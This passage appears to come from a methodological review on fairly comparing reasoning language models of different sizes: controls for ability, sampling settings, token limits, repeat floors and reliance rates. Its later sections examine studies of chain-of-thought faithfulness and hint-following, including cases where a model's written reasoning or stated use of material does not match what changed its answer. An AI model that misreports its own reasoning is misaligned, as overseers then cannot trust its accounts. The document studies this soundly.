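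*Fragile Thoughts* defines robustness as accuracy with the flawed partial solution divided by accuracy with the correct one. For arithmetic errors, robustness rose by 0.194 for each tenfold increase in model size, but for superfluous steps it rose by only 0.006. The increase for arithmetic errors mostly reflects a gap between two groups of models. Five models of 8B parameters or less, counting the estimate for GPT-4o-mini, scored between 0.275 and 0.745, and the other eight scored between 0.918 and 1.000. The study included no model between 8B and 109B in total size, so it can't show whether robustness rises gradually or levels off early. The small effect for superfluous steps is unsurprising because even the small models lost almost no accuracy in that condition.

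Von Recum and colleagues found a similarly uneven result. They interrupted each model's reasoning with text such as a false fact or a Wikipedia paragraph, let the model continue eight times, and counted how often most of the continuations reached the right answer. The 1.5B model recovered least, and they describe the other eight models as performing similarly. They used only problems that every model had solved, to keep the problems within every model's ability. But the screening trap can then lower scores even without an interruption, most of all for the least reliable model, which is probably the smallest.

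One of their further tests suggests that the weakness lies in the model that continues the reasoning, not in the text it continues. The 1.5B model recovered on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own reasoning and on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% when it continued the 1.5B model's reasoning.

The four studies therefore measure different properties, which may not change with size in the same way. Spotting an arithmetic error in a partial solution is itself a mathematical skill, so it is unsurprising that stronger models do it better. Coping with unfamiliar synonyms depends more on what the model knows and how it learned it. The choice of models also matters, because a set that includes models scoring near chance, or that has a wide gap in the middle of its size range, can produce a strong trend that is poor evidence about the sizes in between.

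### Size at equal ability

Researchers can adjust for differences in ability by measuring it on another test and including the score as a covariate, a variable whose influence the analysis tries to hold constant. Kou and colleagues planned to use accuracy on part of MATH-500, with thinking off, but adjusting for ability changes the question the analysis answers.

Suppose that the harm from a misleading rule depends only on ability, and that a model scoring $A$ percent on a separate test loses $40 - 0.4A$ points. Three models of 4B, 8B and 32B score 50%, 60% and 80% on that test, so they lose 20, 16 and 8 points. The total effect of size between the 4B and 32B models is therefore a 12-point smaller loss, which matters to someone choosing among the three. After adjustment for ability, size has no effect, because any two models with the same score lose the same number of points. Both results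 are correct, and a researcher can use the second to learn whether a large model would react differently from an equally able small one.

A small model that matches a large one on an ability test usually has some other advantage that makes up for its size, such as newer training or a better teacher model. Adjusting for ability can therefore mean comparing well-trained small models with less well-trained large ones, so a difference in training may again look like a difference in size.

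The ability test should also be separate from the main experiment. If baseline accuracy on the same problems serves as the covariate, a lucky baseline run makes a model look more able and its accuracy change look worse, so noise alone creates a correlation between ability and accuracy change. The test should be neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and contamination should not favour one family, as it may on MATH-500.

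Within one family, ability and size usually rise together, so separating their effects requires models that break this pattern, such as two generations of the same size. Turning a model's thinking mode on or off can also help, because it often changes ability while the parameter count stays the same, although it also changes how the model works.

### Why three sizes cannot establish a trend

More problems give a more accurate result for each model, but they don't add models. Let $d_m$ be the effect of a condition in model $m$ and $x_m$ the logarithm (base 10) of its size. A simple description is

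$$d_m = a + b\,x_m + u_m + e_m$$

Here $b$ is the change in the effect for each tenfold increase in size. The term $u_m$ is whatever is peculiar to that model, such as its training, and $e_m$ is the error from testing it on a limited number of problems. If these terms have variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2/N$ for $N$ problems, the variance of the estimated slope is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N}{\sum_m (x_m - \bar x)^2}$$

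A larger $N$ reduces only the second term in the numerator. If differences in training typically move a model's result by 5 points ($\tau = 5$), then with models of 7B, 14B and 32B, the sizes in the skill study, the standard error of the slope is about 10.7 points even with an unlimited number of problems. The effect would have to change by about 21 points per tenfold increase in size to stand out from differences in training, and that assumes the researcher knows $\tau$, which can't be estimated reliably from three models. With five models of 1B, 3B, 10B, 30B and 100B, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points.

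A simple count leads to the same conclusion. If size made no difference, the results of three models would still consistently rise or fall with size one time in three. For four models the chance is one in twelve, and for five it is one in sixty. In the first table, the results of the three smaller Qwen3 models are in order of size for both words, but the fourth model's result does not fit that order for either word.

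Testing three models on enough problems can show that those three differ, but supporting a general claim about size requires testing more sizes. A claim about reasoning models in general also requires more families, because models from one family may share a quirk of their developer's methods. In the experiment on "some", the effect of thinking shrank from 4B to 14B in Qwen3, but in the later Qwen3.5 it grew from −11.5 points at 0.8B to −39.1 at both 4B and 9B.

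### A selection procedure

1. Choose at least two families with several sizes each, and aim for five sizes in at least one of them. The Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B provide five sizes with one broad recipe, though the smallest may be at the floor on hard problems. Analyse the 32B model separately.
2. Keep the generation and the training stage constant within each ladder. Record the base model, the training method, any teacher model and the release of every candidate. Kostić and colleagues tested Llama models of 3B, 8B and 70B, but these belong to versions 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3, so they don't form a clean ladder.
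3. Add at least one pair with the same size and different training, to see how far training alone moves the result. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B is available both before and after reinforcement learning, and thinking changed its reading of "some" by −60.3 and −44.9 points respectively.
4. Prefer models whose thinking can be switched on and off in the same weights. For models without a switch, Kou and colleagues inserted an empty thinking block, a format those models had not seen in training, and 11% of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's answers were then invalid.
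5. Measure every model's ability on a separate test without supplied material. Report the relation between size and the effect both with and without adjustment for ability, and say which question each answers.
6. Fix the list of models, and the measure of size, before looking at any results. Otherwise it is easy to drop the one model that spoils a trend and find a good reason afterwards.

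## Running every model under comparable settings

Researchers must keep every setting the same across all conditions for a given model, or a change in settings could be mistaken for an effect of the supplied material. Across models, a fair comparison can use either the same value for every model or the value each developer recommends, and the better choice depends on the setting. A shared value rules out different settings as an explanation for differences in results, while a recommended value lets each model work as its developer intended.

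| Setting, in the order of decision | Fair choice across models |
|---|---|
| Version, precision and software | Exact version on record; same precision and software |
| Chat template | Each model's own |
| System prompt | Same text, or none |
| Position of the material | Same |
| Temperature | Recommended value, with a check at a shared one |
| Thinking effort | Recommended level, plus one other |
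| Token limit | High enough for each model to finish |
| Repeats | Same number |
| Answer extraction | Same rule, tested on every family |

### Version, template and position

A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, so researchers should use a dated version and alternate between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next. For open models, the engine (the software that runs the model) can also affect accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one distilled reasoning model's accuracy on grade-school word problems varied by 16.6 points across five engines.

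Compressed weights are a particular risk in studies of size, because a researcher may compress only the largest model to fit it into memory, so that size and compression change together. The effect of compression is hard to predict. In Verma's tests, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-14B solved five fewer of 164 programming problems than the original, while a compressed Mistral-7B did slightly better than its original, though both differences may be noise.

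Each model should be prompted with its own chat template, because identical treatment can put one model at a disadvantage. Verma gave a Qwen3-14B model multiple-choice questions in its chat template and scored it by the probability of each answer letter at the first position of the reply. The model scored 21.1% this way and 77.2% when it wrote out its answer. The same setup lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6.

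The text inside the template should be the same for all models. Developers' default system prompts differ, and some models have none, so the simplest solution is to put every instruction in the user's message. Any worked examples should also stay in the same order. Verma tried five orders of the same five examples on Qwen3-8B, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

The supplied material should appear at the same point in the conversation for every model, because moving it to a later turn changes the experiment. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked models a factual question and then showed them a document that contradicted the right answer. This tests whether a model will abandon an answer it has already given. But each model's conversation then contains its own first answer, so one model may see the document after answering correctly and another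 after answering incorrectly.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Using the same temperature for every model does not make their outputs equally random. At temperature 1, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step will hardly vary, while one that spreads it over many tokens will vary a lot. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) ran Claude and OpenAI models at 1.0 and open models at the recommended 0.6. This shows how each model behaves in normal use, but a difference between two models could then come from their temperatures.

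Sometimes a provider fixes the temperature. Jeripity Venkata's study included Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, which requires temperature 1. The study also ran the version without thinking at 1 to keep the two comparable, but ran most other models at 0. GPT-4o's written reasoning changed reliably when its answer changed, but Claude's did not. To check whether temperature was responsible, Jeripity Venkata reran GPT-4o at temperature 1 and reports that the pattern was specific to the model. Rerunning an adjustable model at the fixed model's temperature is a good check, but the study did this for only one of the models it compared with Claude.

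Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Computers round the numbers they store, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 add up to two slightly different totals in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, depending on the order. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, fast software chooses this order based on the shape of the computation, which changes when a server batches several requests together.

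These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, but 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in another. The two runs then continued from different words. Users of a hosted model can't prevent this, because batch size depends on how busy the server is, according to a Thinking Machines analysis quoted by Willison (2025).

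Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.2 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1.7 for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the much larger MATH-500, the standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.8. Reasoning models produce long outputs, in which small differences can grow, and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied.

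The noise may also vary with model size, because token probabilities varied more on four GPUs than on two, and larger models often need more GPUs. The skill study ran its open models in BF16 and split the 32B models across two GPUs. Using a 32-bit format, FP32, nearly eliminates the noise. In FP32, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced different text across the twelve setups on only 2.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with over 90% in BF16. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time, and users of hosted models can't select it.

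### Thinking effort

Models do not share a common unit for setting reasoning effort. Gema and colleagues requested a number of thinking tokens from Claude and the open models, but OpenAI's o-series offered only "low", "medium" and "high" and had no option to turn thinking off. Even with the same request, different models produced different amounts of reasoning. A study should therefore report how many tokens each model actually used in each condition.

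The amount of reasoning can change how a model responds to irrelevant material. Gema and colleagues asked models questions such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. The answer was always two, but the prompts included distractors, such as a statement that there is a 61% probability that the fruits are of particular varieties. When the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, while that of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable. With snippets of Python code as distractors, Claude's accuracy fell to about 80%, o3's improved, and DeepSeek-R1's did not change significantly.

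These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But the results show that two models' relative sensitivity to irrelevant text can depend on the effort setting. With little thinking, Claude and o3 would have looked equally resistant to the numerical distractors.

In a second setup, the researchers did not specify how long the models should reason. They sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. With five numerical distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Its accuracy did not fall like this when the researchers requested longer reasoning, so length may not have caused the errors. A model may instead write more once its reasoning has gone wrong.

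The recommended effort level is a reasonable choice for the main comparison because it reflects normal use. Repeating the comparison at one other level shows whether the difference between models depends on effort. Matching the models by tokens used tests which one performs better at equal length, rather than in normal use, and can force one of them to work in an unusual way.

### Token limits and missing answers

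A limit on output length can make a capable model score poorly. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school word problems under several limits, with thinking turned off. The table gives its accuracy and the share of outputs that reached the limit.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Outputs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

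With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used every token for thinking, and accuracy was 8.4%. An equal limit is therefore unfair to models that reason at length. It can also distort the comparison between conditions. If a misleading rule makes a model check its work for longer, more of its answers will be cut off, and accuracy will fall even if the rule never misled it.

To compare models' ability, researchers should set token limits so that every model has an equally low share of unfinished outputs, even if the limits differ. On a separate set of problems, they can raise each model's limit until almost every output finishes in the condition with the longest reasoning, then use that limit in every condition. A higher limit doesn't necessarily make outputs much longer. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, average length rose only from 290 to 293. A shared limit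 is right if the question is what each model can do within a fixed token budget, because running out of tokens is then part of the result.

In the skill study, ordinary open models could use up to 1,024 output tokens per logic problem, and long-reasoning models could use up to 6,144 in reruns meant to fix truncated answers. Even so, 39 to 66 of DSR1-32B's 300 outputs in each condition had no readable final answer (a parse rate of 78% to 87%). Its accuracy changes were between −3 and +5 points, so a difference in the number of missing answers could have created or hidden any of them. The GPT-5.4 results don't have this problem because Hu and colleagues could read all of those models' answers.

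An invented example with similar numbers shows how much the treatment of missing answers matters. At baseline, a model gives readable answers to 261 of 300 problems and gets 213 right. With the supplied material, it gives 234 readable answers and gets 204 right. The 39 problems without a readable answer at baseline still have none, and another 27 lose theirs, including 18 that the model had solved at baseline.

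| Treatment of missing answers | Baseline | With material | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 71% | 68% | −3 |
| Keep only the 234 problems answered both times | 83% | 87% | +4 |
| Worst case for the material | 84% | 68% | −16 |
| Best case for the material | 71% | 90% | +19 |

Counting missing answers as wrong shows what a user would get within the limit, but it doesn't separate unfinished reasoning from bad reasoning. Dropping those problems avoids this, but it may remove problems where the material caused trouble, and it often removes the hardest ones, which tend to need the longest reasoning. The worst case assumes that every missing baseline answer would have been right and every missing answer with the material wrong, and the best case assumes the reverse. The result with no missing answers must lie between these bounds, but they are far apart. If we assume that the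 39 problems unanswered in both conditions would have had the same result in each, the range narrows to −3 to +6 points, which still doesn't settle whether the material helped.

The best remedy is to raise the limit and rerun the model in all conditions. If answers are still missing, it is sensible to count them as wrong in the main accuracy result and report the other figures next to it. A difference between two models is convincing if the same model scores higher however the missing answers are handled.

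Dropping answers is especially risky when models lose different shares of them. Jeripity Venkata excluded answers that matched neither the correct fact nor the document's false one. On obscure facts, this removed 22% of answers for Llama and 51% for Gemini, so the remaining answers came from quite different sets of questions. Many of the excluded answers, including hedged answers and invented facts, were not formatting failures and may be important reactions to the document.

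### Repeats

Running each problem several times in each condition reduces the noise from sampling and rounding. The result for a problem is the share of correct runs. If a model solves a problem in three of five runs at baseline and in all five with the material, the gain is 0.4. A single pair of runs would show either no change or a gain of 1.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, accuracy varied much less between hardware setups when it was averaged over many runs. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 in BF16, the standard deviation between setups was 9.2 points with one run at temperature 0. With random sampling at temperature 0.7, it was 1.7 points for the average of 16 runs and 0.4 for the average of 64. The sampled runs covered six setups instead of twelve, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reduction.

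Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs when the budget allows, and a single FP32 run at temperature 0 when it doesn't. Using FP32 makes the result easier to reproduce, but a single run still shows only one of the lines of reasoning the model might have followed.

Every model should be run the same number of times in every condition, including the baseline. Repeated baseline runs provide the repeat floor, which is needed to correct reliance rates. Gema and colleagues used three runs for each requested amount of thinking and five when models chose their own length. The right number depends on how small a difference the study needs to detect.

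### From the output to a score

A program usually extracts the final answer from the model's output, and the extraction rule can change the score. Verma scored one set of Qwen3-8B outputs with three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%, and searching for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign gave 54.6%. The phrase search often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

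The same extraction rule should apply to all models, but a rule that suits one family's style may fail on another's. Someone should therefore check a sample of outputs by hand for each family. The sample should cover every condition, because supplied material can change how a model presents its answer, as with the skills in the skill study, which included an output format.

Some studies don't ask for a written answer at all and instead compare the probabilities that a model gives to different texts. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and replaced common words with very rare ones. They used three readouts, or ways of obtaining the model's judgement:

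- which sentence the model finds more probable
- the same comparison after a statement that the sentence is grammatically acceptable
- the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the sentence is acceptable

The table shows the change in accuracy from common to very rare words, in percentage points, for two instruction-tuned models.

| Readout | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Gemma-4-31B-it | Llama minus Gemma |
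|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.4 |
| With the statement | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Yes or no | −4.5 | −1.4 | −3.1 |

Rare words appear to hurt Gemma more than Llama when accuracy is measured by sentence probability, but they hurt Llama more when it is measured by the yes-or-no question. The models and sentences are the same, so the readout alone reverses the comparison. This may be partly because Gemma was near the floor under sentence probability, with an average accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 88.3% under the yes-or-no question.

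These models judged the sentences without writing any reasoning. For reasoning models, the final written answer is usually the best output to compare across models, because it comes after the reasoning and every provider supplies it.

### When some models hide their reasoning

Researchers may not be able to run every model under the same conditions if they can access the reasoning of only some models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, gave ten models 158 altered Chinese reasoning problems. In one condition, the prompt included the correct answer, and in another, it contained only the problem. Three more conditions supplied a chain of reasoning with the answer visible, masked or removed. These three required access to a model's reasoning, so the researchers ran all five conditions on only five models. They ran just the first two on the three OpenAI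 and two Gemini models.

The study's headline drop of 26.9 points therefore compares different sets of models. Accuracy averaged 84.75% across ten models with the answer supplied, and 57.85% across only five with a masked chain. Those five averaged 89.5% with the answer supplied, so their accuracy fell by 31.6 points. The missing models made the effect look smaller here, but in another study they could just as easily make it look larger.

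Researchers can avoid this by taking the chains of reasoning from one source outside the comparison and giving every model the same text. A model can read a supplied chain without revealing its own. If some conditions still work for only a few models, the results from those conditions belong in a separate analysis with a baseline from the same models.

Visible reasoning isn't always comparable either. Some providers return the model's internal thinking, while others show only the explanation in its reply. Jeripity Venkata compared internal thinking with explanations for three models, using questions where a model had given opposite answers under different instructions. The internal thinking differed more between the two answers than the explanations did (average similarity 0.71 against 0.79), mostly because of Gemini. Comparing one model's thinking with another's explanation could therefore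 produce a difference unrelated to how the models reason.

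## Measuring reliance in the same way for every model

Even under comparable settings, a reliance rate of 30% can have different causes in different models. One model may have followed the supplied material, another may have been guessing, and a third may have reacted as it would to any extra text. To compare them, researchers need to know which answers the models switched to and how many answers would have changed without the material.

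### Three kinds of changed answer

Besides helpful and harmful flips, there are correctness-preserving flips, from one wrong answer to another. If $h$, $b$ and $w$ are the numbers of each among $N$ problems, the reliance rate and the accuracy change are

$$R = \frac{h + b + w}{N}, \qquad \Delta\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{h - b}{N}$$

A true-or-false problem has only one wrong answer, so $w$ is zero. If every answer is also readable, the reliance rate is the sum of the helpful and harmful shares, and the accuracy change is the helpful share minus the harmful share. The table shows the arithmetic for two results that Hu and colleagues report on their 300 logic problems.

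| Model and condition | Helpful | Harmful | Reliance rate | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, paraphrase | 150 | 8 | 158/300 = 52.7% | 142/300 = +47.3 points |
| Qwen-7B, content swap | 42 | 46 | 88/300 = 29.3% | −4/300 = −1.3 points |

The content swap changed 88 of Qwen-7B's answers but barely changed its accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would miss most of the effect. Reliance doesn't show whether changes are good or bad, so accuracy is also needed to see that nearly all of GPT-5.4-nano's changes were improvements.

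The published reliance rate for Qwen-7B in this condition is 32%, not 29.3%, probably because Hu and colleagues leave out problems without a readable answer or a valid record of stated use. The 88 flips are 32% of about 275 problems. With these exclusions, a model that produces more unreadable output is tested on a smaller and possibly easier set, so a study should publish the number of problems behind every rate.

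The equations can also be used to check published figures. With the content swap, DSR1-7B had 56 helpful and 67 harmful flips, which implies a loss of nearly 4 points. The results table lists a gain of 1 point, and too few of that model's outputs were unreadable to explain the difference, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

With open answers, the reliance rate and accuracy change no longer determine the number of each kind of flip. On the 283 mathematics problems, the correct skill changed about 15% of Qwen-14B's answers and left its accuracy the same. Those changes could be 21 helpful and 21 harmful flips, or 42 moves from one wrong answer to another. Distinguishing these cases requires separate counts of helpful flips, harmful flips and moves between wrong answers.

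### How often answers change on their own

The repeat floor is the share of answers that change when the model gets the identical prompt twice. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false problem correctly with probability $p$ on each run. Two independent runs disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse, so the probability of a disagreement is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.50 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.095 at $p = 0.95$. Even a model that is right 95% of the time on every problem would change nearly 10% of its answers with no new material in the prompt.

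Accuracy alone does not determine the floor, which also depends on how much the model's chance of success varies between problems. Averaged over a set, the floor is $2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem and $\bar p$ is its expected accuracy over the set. A model with an expected accuracy of 75% has a floor of 37.5% if it has a 75% chance of solving each problem, but a floor of zero if it always solves three-quarters of the problems and never solves the rest.

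Accuracy sets an upper limit of $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$ on the floor. The table compares this limit with the published reliance rates for the correct logic skill.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Highest possible repeat floor | Reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 58% | 49% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | 41% | 56% |

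For nine of the twelve models, the reliance rate is below the limit, so the rate alone can't rule out that noise caused every change. Noise probably didn't cause them all, especially for the six open models, because greedy decoding makes reruns much more alike than independent guesses. But Hu and colleagues ran the baseline only once, so we can't calculate the actual noise floor from their data.

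Greedy decoding can bring the repeat floor close to zero, but adding any text can still change an answer that was nearly tied with another. The neutral-text floor measures this effect as the share of answers that change when the experimenter adds irrelevant text of similar length and form. A study of sampled outputs needs both floors to distinguish the model's own instability from the effect of adding text of any kind.

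### Why subtracting a floor is not enough

In the skill study, the irrelevant skill is the closest to a neutral text. Subtracting its reliance rate from the correct skill's rate considerably changes how the models compare.

| Model | Correct skill | Irrelevant skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 29% | 44% | −15 |
| Qwen-14B | 29% | 31% | −2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38% | 37% | +1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 10% | +46 |

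Before the effect of irrelevant text is subtracted, GPT-5.4-nano appears to be about twice as reliant on the skill as Qwen-7B. After subtraction, the difference is large for GPT-5.4-nano and negative for Qwen-7B. A negative difference can't be the share of answers that depended on the skill. It means only that the irrelevant text disturbed Qwen-7B more than the correct procedure did. Of all twelve models, only the two GPT-5.4 models have a difference above 3 points.

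An irrelevant text is an imperfect floor because a model may still try to apply it. Any answers that change for this reason raise the floor and make the correct material look less influential.

Subtracting totals also hides the direction of the changes. Qwen-14B's difference is −2, although only the correct skill clearly raised its accuracy. Its published figures imply about 23% helpful and 6% harmful flips with the correct skill, compared with 16% and 15% with the irrelevant one. Subtracting the floor separately for each direction shows that the correct skill produced about 7 percentage points more helpful flips and 9 points fewer harmful ones than the irrelevant skill.

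Subtracting the repeat floor can mislead even when the floor is measured perfectly. Suppose material raises a model's chance of solving each true-or-false problem from 0.6 to 0.9. An answer without the material and an answer with it will disagree on 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42% of problems. The repeat floor at baseline is 48%, so subtraction gives −6 points for material that greatly helped. This happens because the material made the answers more stable, which the baseline floor doesn't reflect.

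The solution is to run both conditions at least twice and subtract the average of their two floors. With probability $p_i$ at baseline and $q_i$ with the material, the algebra for problem $i$ simplifies to

$$\underbrace{p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{disagreement between conditions}} - \underbrace{\big[p_i(1-p_i) + q_i(1-q_i)\big]}_{\text{average of the two floors}} = (q_i - p_i)^2$$

In the example, the floor with the material is 18%, the average floor is 33%, and the excess is 42 − 33 = 9%, which is the square of the 0.3 change in probability. The expected excess is never negative, and it is zero only if the material changed no probabilities. The excess therefore means the same thing for stable and unstable models. With more than two possible answers, it is half the sum of the squared changes in the answers' probabilities.

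This calculation requires independent sampled runs, so it doesn't suit greedy decoding. Because it squares the changes, small shifts are hard to detect. A change of 0.1 in every probability produces an excess of only 1%. To separate the effect of the material's meaning from the effect of adding text, researchers can replace the baseline with a neutral text and run it equally often.

### Moves towards a hinted answer

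When a misleading hint points to a specific wrong answer, the number of times a model switches to that answer is more informative than the total number of times it changes its answer. Some switches to the hinted answer are still accidental, and the number of switches to wrong options that the hint did not mention helps to estimate how many.

Suppose two models each answer 200 four-option questions correctly. The experimenter then adds a hint favouring one wrong option, which leaves two other wrong options.

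| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the hinted option | 60 | 60 |
| Moves to the two other wrong options | 20 | 60 |
| Expected accidental moves to the hinted option | 10 | 30 |
| Moves left after correction | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) |

If accidental changes fall equally on every wrong option, each of the two unhinted options shows how many would have reached the hinted one anyway. For $n$ options, $m_h$ moves to the hinted option and $m_o$ moves to the other wrong options, the corrected rate is

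$$\frac{1}{N}\left(m_h - \frac{m_o}{n-2}\right)$$

The two models look equally suggestible before the correction, but Model A is more suggestible after it. The correction also removes much of the screening trap, since an answer that was right by luck at baseline can change to any of the wrong options on the next run. The correction doesn't work for true-or-false problems, because the only wrong option is the hinted one.

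Wrong options are seldom equally plausible, though, so the correction will be too small if the hint always supports the most plausible one. Choosing the hinted option at random, and using the same choice for every model, reduces this problem. A second run without the hint is better because it directly measures how often each model switches to that option without being prompted to.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 four-option questions with six kinds of hint, including one that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user and one placed in metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. The study reports 41,832 runs, exactly one plain run and six hinted runs for each question and model, so there are no repeated plain runs to show how often answers change without a hint. Young set the temperature to 0 and fixed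 the random seed, but reached the models through a hosted service, where identical requests can still produce different answers. Some of the 10,276 changes may therefore have nothing to do with the hints.

### The dispute over size

The disagreement between Lanham and colleagues and Bentham and colleagues is also about a reliance rate, but one that measures reliance on the model's own written reasoning rather than on supplied material.

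Lanham and colleagues suggested two reasons why reliance peaked at 13 billion parameters. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from written reasoning, so they may not have been able to use it. Larger models could often find the answer without it.

Lanham and colleagues tested the second idea on addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers. Written reasoning changed the answer less often in larger models and on easier problems. The models had to write out a number, so a preference for a particular answer letter can't explain this result. They left out the two smallest models, which did not consistently return a whole number, so the results support the decline among larger models but provide little evidence about the smallest ones.

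Bentham and colleagues found the letter bias when they examined the low reliance of small models. Their results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show how large the bias's effect can be.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Answers changed by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 21.8% | 64.4% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 23.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.6% | 33.4% |
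| Llama 2 13B | 63.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.7% | 23.6% |

All three Pythia models scored at about chance, yet their reliance rates ranged from almost zero to two-thirds. The 70M model almost always chose the same letter. Without reasoning, it scored 100% on TruthfulQA, where the right answer is originally always "A", but only 26% after Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options.

Bentham and colleagues divided the share of unchanged answers by the rate at which a model chose the same letter after the answer options were shuffled. The resulting measure correlated closely with accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.74), and they concluded that it was too simple to measure faithfulness.

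A simple calculation suggests that the correction produces much of this correlation. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of four-option questions, with or without reasoning, and guesses the rest at random. Its answers with and without reasoning agree on a share $k + (1-k)/4$ of the questions, which is also its accuracy. After the options are randomly shuffled, it picks the same letter a quarter of the time, because a known answer moves to a random position and a guess is random anyway. The corrected measure is therefore four times the model's accuracy.

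Bentham and colleagues also tried shuffling the options between the runs with and without reasoning. The correlation with accuracy rose to $R^2$ = 0.86, as expected from the same calculation, because the share of matching answers then equals the accuracy. In both versions, the corrected measure mostly reflects how often the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. That is one valid sense of "did not need the reasoning", but it doesn't show whether the reasoning was honest.

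The trend in Llama 2 survived the correction, but it too is weaker evidence than it appears. Before correction, reliance fell between 7B and 70B on only five of the eight tasks. The trend also covers only three sizes, and Bentham and colleagues compressed the 70B model to 4 bits to fit it into memory, so size and compression changed together.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems by inserting flawed reasoning, written by OpenAI's o3, at the start of a model's own thinking. A model counted as faithful if its output was coherent from reasoning to answer both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed the position it took in its reasoning or its answer. A model could coherently change course by identifying the flaw, but it failed if it dropped the argument without acknowledging the flaw and gave the right answer.

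Their results show no consistent effect of size.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B, 32B) | 42.0% | 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7B, 32B) | 61.4% | 64.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama (8B, 70B) | 58.5% | 56.5% |
| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 32.1% | 27.5% |

The jump in Qwen3 is partly an artefact. On the paper-review task, the 8B model often left its thinking empty and scored 3.1%. Han and colleagues exclude this result from their later analyses, but the overall figure appears to include it. Without that task, the published figures imply scores of about 49% for the 8B model and 72% for the other. The two models were also trained differently, and training clearly affects the score. MiMo-7B scored 60.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 46.3% when reinforcement learning followed it. OLMo-3-7B fell similarly, from 61.4% to 50.9%.

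Han and colleagues also found almost no relation between accuracy and faithfulness after removing the average effects of model and task (r = 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). This is compatible with the correlation that Bentham and colleagues found, because they compared accuracy across models and tasks without removing either effect. Removing each model's average takes out the differences between strong and weak models that drove their correlation. The correlation that Han and colleagues report therefore measures whether a model is more faithful on the tasks where it does unusually well, and the interval is wide enough to allow a modest relation.

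The RFEval score isn't a reliance rate either. Most failures occurred because the model was incoherent after flawed reasoning was inserted, and only a minority because the flawed reasoning didn't influence it. A model could react strongly to the flawed reasoning and still score badly because its final answer didn't match its revised reasoning.

Together, the three studies give some support to the idea that stronger models more often reach the same answer without written reasoning because they have already learned it. The studies don't establish that larger models reason less faithfully.

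### Scores for stated use

Reliance also affects scores meant to measure how accurately a model reports what it used. Hu and colleagues' fidelity score is twice the number of problems where the answer changed and the model claimed to have used the skill, divided by the number of changed answers plus the number of claims. A score of 1 means that the model claimed to have used the skill on exactly the problems where its answer changed.

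If a model claims use on every problem, the overlap is simply the set of changed answers, and the score becomes

$$\frac{2RN}{RN + N} = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

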